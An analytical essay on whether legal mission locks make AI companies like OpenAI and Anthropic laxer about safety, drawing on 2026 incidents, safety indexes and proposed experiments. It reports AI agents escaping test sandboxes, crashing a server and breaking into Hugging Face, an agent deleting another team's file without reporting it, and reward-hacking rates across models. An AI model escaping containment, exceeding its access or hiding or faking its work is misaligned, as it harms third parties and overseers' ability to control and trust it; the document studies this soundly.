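### A test that OpenAI let continue

The OpenAI decision most like a manager's approval of a short safety test came in the summer of 2026. Not For Private Gain describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills repeatedly escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and carried out more than 17,000 actions there over a weekend.

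Several people at OpenAI evidently saw a risk and decided to accept it. The campaigners' detailed account includes an employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that staff had become used to them. People who have seen several small escapes end harmlessly may expect the next one to do the same, whatever they think of their employer's morals. Licensing would be a plausible explanation if they had written that OpenAI's safety team was too good to let anything serious happen, but the account includes no such message.

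The foundation's committee has the right to oversee this kind of decision, but the public doesn't know whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. A committee that learns of problems only after they happen can't prevent them, though its existence may still reassure the staff. OpenAI has since slowed some of its training and promised new safeguards.

### Anthropic's new scaling policy

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models until it had suitable safeguards, even if that meant pausing while others continued. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone and put more weight on publishing risk reports and on safety goals that it hopes to meet. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* calls the policy "the mast it untied", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to a mast so that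 he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models. The reasoning was that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Of the decisions critics call lax, this one was justified in terms closest to those that moral licensing predicts. Part of the reasoning is about competition. If three rivals will build a dangerous model next year regardless, one company's pause may achieve little, and anyone could accept that argument without feeling virtuous. The rest depends on Anthropic being one of the careful developers, because the world loses nothing when a careless one pauses. This makes the company's good character part of its justification for continuing.

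But a reason that mentions the company's character may still be a good one. A hospital with an excellent surgical record can sensibly take on operations that others should refuse. To show licensing, we'd need evidence that the trust or the mission made people at Anthropic overestimate how careful they were, and Kaplan's statement doesn't provide it.

The later rule that the board and the trust must approve arguments of this kind is some evidence against complacency, since people who felt entitled to take the risk wouldn't need to require this approval. Whether the rule works depends on how sceptical the two bodies are. If trustees approve the argument every time, managers could become more confident in it than they would have been without the review.

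By October Anthropic was describing its plans to investors in a filing. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down the development of advanced AI unless the rest of the industry did too. He also thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company using its virtue to justify a risk would be more likely to exaggerate that willingness, but one that wants to sell shares has an ordinary reason to understate it.

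### The risk report that METR corrected

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. In a November review, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report understated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Using internal company data, METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference.

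The error matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and a low estimate makes it easier for Anthropic to stay below it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

This case is worth examining for moral credentials because the right answer was debatable. If the report's writers thought of themselves as unusually honest about risk, they might have checked a convenient estimate less carefully than an inconvenient one. No published messages show this. The writers also had a conflict of interest, because a higher estimate would have brought extra obligations, and that conflict could have produced the same error at a company with no mission. The error could also have been an honest mistake about something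 hard to measure.

Anthropic did let METR examine the internal data that exposed the problem. Giving a critic this access is consistent with the mission, and it led to an embarrassing result that a company interested only in looking good would have avoided. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but Anthropic is citing safety as a reason to tell the public less about a risk, and outsiders can't check its claim without seeing the evidence.

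### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic has also made decisions that cost it money. It asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic wouldn't drop its request, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation.

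Anthropic's refusal of the government's terms is evidence that its mission sometimes restrains it, since a company that used its mission only for show would probably have accepted them. The refusal was also costly, and in laboratory experiments costly good deeds tended to lead to consistent behavior later. But we can't conclude from the refusal that the trust made the difference, because the founders might have acted from conviction under any legal form.

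It also doesn't rule out later licensing. After defying the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders might have felt that nobody could doubt their motives. The understated risk report came several months afterwards, which is consistent with licensing, but almost any lapse in that period would be too, because a large company makes hundreds of decisions in a few months and some will look careless.

The dates don't support a link between the refusal and the new scaling policy. Both became public in the same week of February 2026, the policy slightly earlier, and a company doesn't rewrite its main safety rules in a few days. The refusal could have licensed the rewrite only if Anthropic's leaders already expected to refuse and gave themselves moral credit for it in advance. Prospective licensing allows for that in theory, but then it could explain a lapse either before or after the good deed.

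### Competition and investors

Competition explains more of these decisions than licensing does, and with fewer assumptions. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for changing its scaling policy. According to Mowshowitz, the company also claims it will lose to its rivals unless AI can increasingly improve AI. A manager who believes this has reason to hurry even if they feel guilty about skipping weeks of testing.

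Pressure from investors is harder to judge. Zinner reports that Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for computing. Sharma suggests that boards should check whether they could afford to delay a launch by 90 days. If the payments are spread evenly, then over 90 days Anthropic would owe

70.7 × 90 / 365 = $17.4 billion

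The company raised about $117 billion after costs when it went public, enough to cover that almost seven times. It could afford a delay even if it earned nothing during it. The big suppliers that bought shares in the private sale got no general voting rights, and the founders and the trust together choose the whole board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would hurt employees whose pay includes stock. OpenAI's investors can't remove the foundation's directors either, but they could insist on better terms before supplying more money, and OpenAI's history suggests that this leverage matters.

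These explanations are least convincing for decisions that did little to help a company beat its rivals. Stopping one hacking test for a week in June would not have let a rival overtake OpenAI. Future studies of licensing should concentrate on small decisions like that one, where no launch date or large sum of money was at stake. Internal messages about such decisions would be more useful than another public statement about why a company can't slow down.

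### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Both companies have relied on versions of the argument that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to be among the first to build it. Anthropic quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "ensuring democratic nations maintain leadership in responsible AI development is essential" for global security, which applies the argument to countries.

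This is a claim about consequences. It is true if the careful company makes a disaster less likely and false if it doesn't, whatever its founders feel about themselves. Suppose that if a careless company leads the field, there is a 10% chance of disaster. If a careful company leads, the chance is 6%. A careful company that joins the race has an even chance of leading it, but the extra competition makes everyone hurry, which adds one percentage point. All these numbers are invented. The chance of disaster is then

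0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 10% + 1% = 9%

Without the careful company it would be 10%, so joining helps. But suppose the founders are wrong about themselves, and with their company in the lead the chance would really be 9%:

0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 10% + 1% = 10.5%

Now joining makes things worse. The reasoning is the same in both cases, and only the founders' estimate of their own carefulness has changed.

Licensing could do the most damage when the founders estimate how careful they are. They can study how fast competitors are moving, but in this case they are judging their own character. A charter, a trust and a costly stand against the Pentagon all suggest that they are careful. Some of this is legitimate evidence, because a trust that really can stop a release does make the company safer. Licensing would mean that the founders raise their estimate by more than such safeguards have reduced the risk, and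 so accept an argument they would have questioned from a rival.

The argument for building AI more safely than a rival is also easy to reuse. OpenAI's founders were worried about what Google might do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build AI in a way they considered safer. If each company now thinks it is the more careful of the two, at least one of them is wrong. That wouldn't show that mission locks caused the mistake, since people at companies without one also tend to think well of themselves.

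OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first. This promise could help test how sincerely people hold the argument that someone careful should win. Someone who cares only about the consequences should be willing to keep the promise, because it doesn't matter to them which careful company leads. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the promise still stands and to explain what it has done to prepare for it. A convincing answer would name the conditions under which OpenAI would accept that a rival such as Anthropic was careful enough to assist. If no rival could ever meet those conditions, the argument would have become a reason for OpenAI in particular to win.

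## Comparisons of safety conduct across AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in two published comparisons in which outsiders scored AI developers on safety, and their models had the seven best results in a test of how often AI agents cheat. If mission locks made companies much more willing to take risks, these two mission-locked companies should tend to score worse than ordinary ones. The results are therefore evidence against a large licensing effect, but a smaller one could easily go undetected in these scores.

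### Commitments to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what that company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

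OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Anthropic second with 80.0%. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta followed. These six companies, the members of an industry association for developers of the most advanced models called the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Mission locks explain little of that gap, because four of the six members are conventional companies. Those four averaged 70.8%, about 11 points below the average for OpenAI and Anthropic.

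Another mission-bound company also did badly. Inflection, a start-up founded as a public benefit corporation, scored 36.7%, and only Apple scored lower. But Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024, so the company may have had few people left to publish anything.

The scoring method is also poor at detecting licensing because it counts only good deeds. Companies got a point for a constructive step even if they also did something that contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

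One indicator relates more closely to who can stop a release. It required evidence that a company gives its trust and safety team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got this point. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to get the point for testing their models for every type of risk named in the commitments.

### The Future of Life Institute index

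The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than public promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas.

One of the 37 indicators, company structure, covers whether a company's legal setup includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Counting it here would be circular, because a company would get credit for safe conduct just for having such commitments. The published grades don't separate this indicator from the rest of its area, governance and accountability, so the third column of the table leaves out the whole area and averages the letter grades in the other five, with B worth 3, C worth 2 and so on. These averages run slightly low because the institute rounds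 scores down to the nearest letter grade.

| Company | Published overall score | Average without governance | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (locked) | 2.66 | 2.5 | B− |
| OpenAI (locked) | 2.28 | 2.1 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.0 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.0 | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.7 | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.7 | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.3 | D− |
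| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.1 | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI still rank highest when the governance grades are excluded, but OpenAI is barely ahead of Google DeepMind. The two have the same grade for current harms, the area that depends most on measured results, such as model performance on safety benchmarks.

Disclosure also raises a company's score on the index. The institute sent all nine companies a survey, and the five that answered have the highest overall scores. Answering was one of the indicators, and it let a company supply evidence that the experts would not otherwise have seen. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, didn't answer this one and fell from fourth place to seventh.

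The institute's findings on broken promises are more useful for comparing conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system is eroding. The same four companies had also reversed earlier bans on military use. Only two of the four have locks, so a lock isn't needed to explain the retreat. However, this comparison doesn't cover the companies that promised least, because they had no such pledges to weaken.

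### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, once had a lock too, though a weak one. According to the Future of Life Institute, it registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation a month later. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it quietly gave up that status, but it still claimed to be a benefit corporation in court a year later, during its lawsuit against OpenAI.

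xAI therefore belongs with the conventional companies in the 2026 index. Its low score can't show whether dropping the lock made it less careful, because the institute published its first index in December 2024, when the lock was already gone.

The xAI case points to a bias in all these comparisons. If companies that care less about safety are more likely to drop their locks, the companies that still have one will look more careful even if locks have no effect. Counting xAI as locked because it used to be would create the opposite bias, by blaming the lock for conduct that came two years after it ended.

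### How often AI agents cheat

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, which is when an AI agent takes a shortcut that earns a good score instead of doing the job properly. The test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was told to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

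OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

These figures measure how models behave, which only indirectly reflects the decisions of the people who built them. A company may spend more on training its agents not to cheat because it cares about safety, or because customers won't pay for an agent that fakes its work. It may also just be better at training. Models from the same company also differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as its best Gemini 4 model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%. Neither company's legal form can explain the differences among its own models. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures how well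 agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

There is also a conflict of interest, because Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee and is a co-founder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private tests to AI developers. The ranking may still be right, but it would be more convincing if a group with no ties to OpenAI got the same result.

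A company can also handle a well-behaved model carelessly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Morris reports in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that agents from Meta and Moonshot AI also crossed the boundaries of their tests.

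### Why good scores don't rule out licensing

Safety-minded founders are more likely to want a legal lock on their company's mission, and their companies would probably score well under any legal form. This could hide a licensing effect, but the White House scores limit how large that effect could be. OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 81.7% out of a possible 100%, so their locks can't have lowered their scores by more than about 18 points on average. An effect of 5 points is quite possible, because the same founders might have scored 87% without a lock, and the published table can't rule that out.

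Among companies without a mission lock, Google DeepMind may be the most similar to these, since its founders also worried early on about dangerous AI. It scores only slightly below OpenAI in both comparisons, which suggests that the founders' attitudes, or the resources of a leading developer, matter more than the mission lock. But the match is rough, because Google DeepMind is part of a huge, profitable company and can withstand delays that a start-up can't.

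Scores based on disclosure could also rise as a company's conduct got worse, if publishing a long safety report made managers feel freer to cut a test that outsiders never hear about. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what individual companies tell it, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Paul Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that few current indicators meet.

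The experts' impressions could also raise the scores of mission-bound companies. The experts knew which company they were grading, and they might have given a company with a publicly stated safety mission the benefit of the doubt, as prosecutors in bribery cases seem to have done for companies known for good works.

### Too few companies

Suppose an index ranks seven companies, two of which have a lock. The number of different pairs that could take the top two places is

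7 × 6 / 2 = 21

If locks made no difference and every order were equally likely, the two locked companies would still take the top two places one time in 21 (4.8%), and the bottom two equally often. A top-two finish therefore only just passes the usual 5% significance test. It fails if the researchers would have counted either extreme as a finding, because the chance of one or the other is two in 21 (9.5%).

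The 2026 index ranks nine companies, which lowers the probability that the two locked companies would take the top two places by chance to 1 in 36, or 2.8%. But this figure depends on how we classify xAI. If we counted it as locked, the three locked companies would rank first, second and seventh. Of the 84 possible sets of three places, 11 have an average rank at least that good, so the probability would rise to 13%.

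Adding more indexes doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic are the same two companies in each one. If both publish a lot because they have large safety teams, they will score higher on every index that rewards publishing. Detecting a modest effect, the size of Kuper and Bott's higher corrected estimate, would take far more companies, about 485 with locks and 485 without.

### Designs for a direct test

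Because there are few AI companies to compare, an experiment could instead randomly assign employees within one company. Some would read the company's mission statement and others a neutral text, such as its travel policy. All of them would then read the same file on a model that has been tested for four weeks and has a few unexplained failures, and decide whether to release it or test it for two more weeks. The result would be licensing if the employees who read the mission statement were more willing to release the model, and consistency if they were less willing.

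A third group could read a list of the company's safety achievements over the past year. Mullen and Monin's review suggests this group would be most likely to feel licensed. Researchers could also have half of each group answer in front of colleagues, to test whether licensing depends on having an audience. The files should describe real releases whose outcomes are known. Otherwise it would be hard to tell whether a group that approved more releases was reckless or just less timid about safe models.

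The experiment would need about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3. Detecting an effect of 0.15, as in *Many Labs 3*, would take about 700 per group, or 2,100 employees across three groups, before splitting them by audience. Several companies could pool their staff, as long as each one randomly assigned its own employees.

This experiment would measure the effect of thinking about the mission, which is not quite the same as the effect of legally binding the company to it. Employees who read the travel policy still know that they work for a company with a charter. Running the same experiment at a conventional developer, using its statement of values, would help separate the two effects. If the reminder had the same effect there, the effect would come from the inspiring words, and the legal form would add nothing.

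A second experiment could test whether a mission lock, such as a benefit trust, makes outside reviewers less watchful. Researchers would give outside engineers, or officials who review AI models, the same incomplete safety report. Half would read that it came from a company with a benefit trust and half that it came from an ordinary corporation. If the first half found fewer gaps or asked for fewer extra tests, then reviewers would be checking less carefully because they knew about the lock. This experiment would be easier to run than the first because it doesn't need a company's cooperation.

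Neither experiment covers real releases, which researchers would need internal records to study. Anthropic's trust gained its power to choose directors in stages, some tied to dates and others to how much money the company had raised. Researchers could compare, before and after each stage, how long Anthropic tested its models, how many planned tests it skipped and how often managers overruled a warning. The stages tied to dates would be better for this because raising money brings its own pressures. Rivals' records from the same months would show how much of any change was due to competition. If Anthropic's testing got shorter relative to its rivals' just after the trust gained a seat, licensing and risk compensation would both be plausible reasons.
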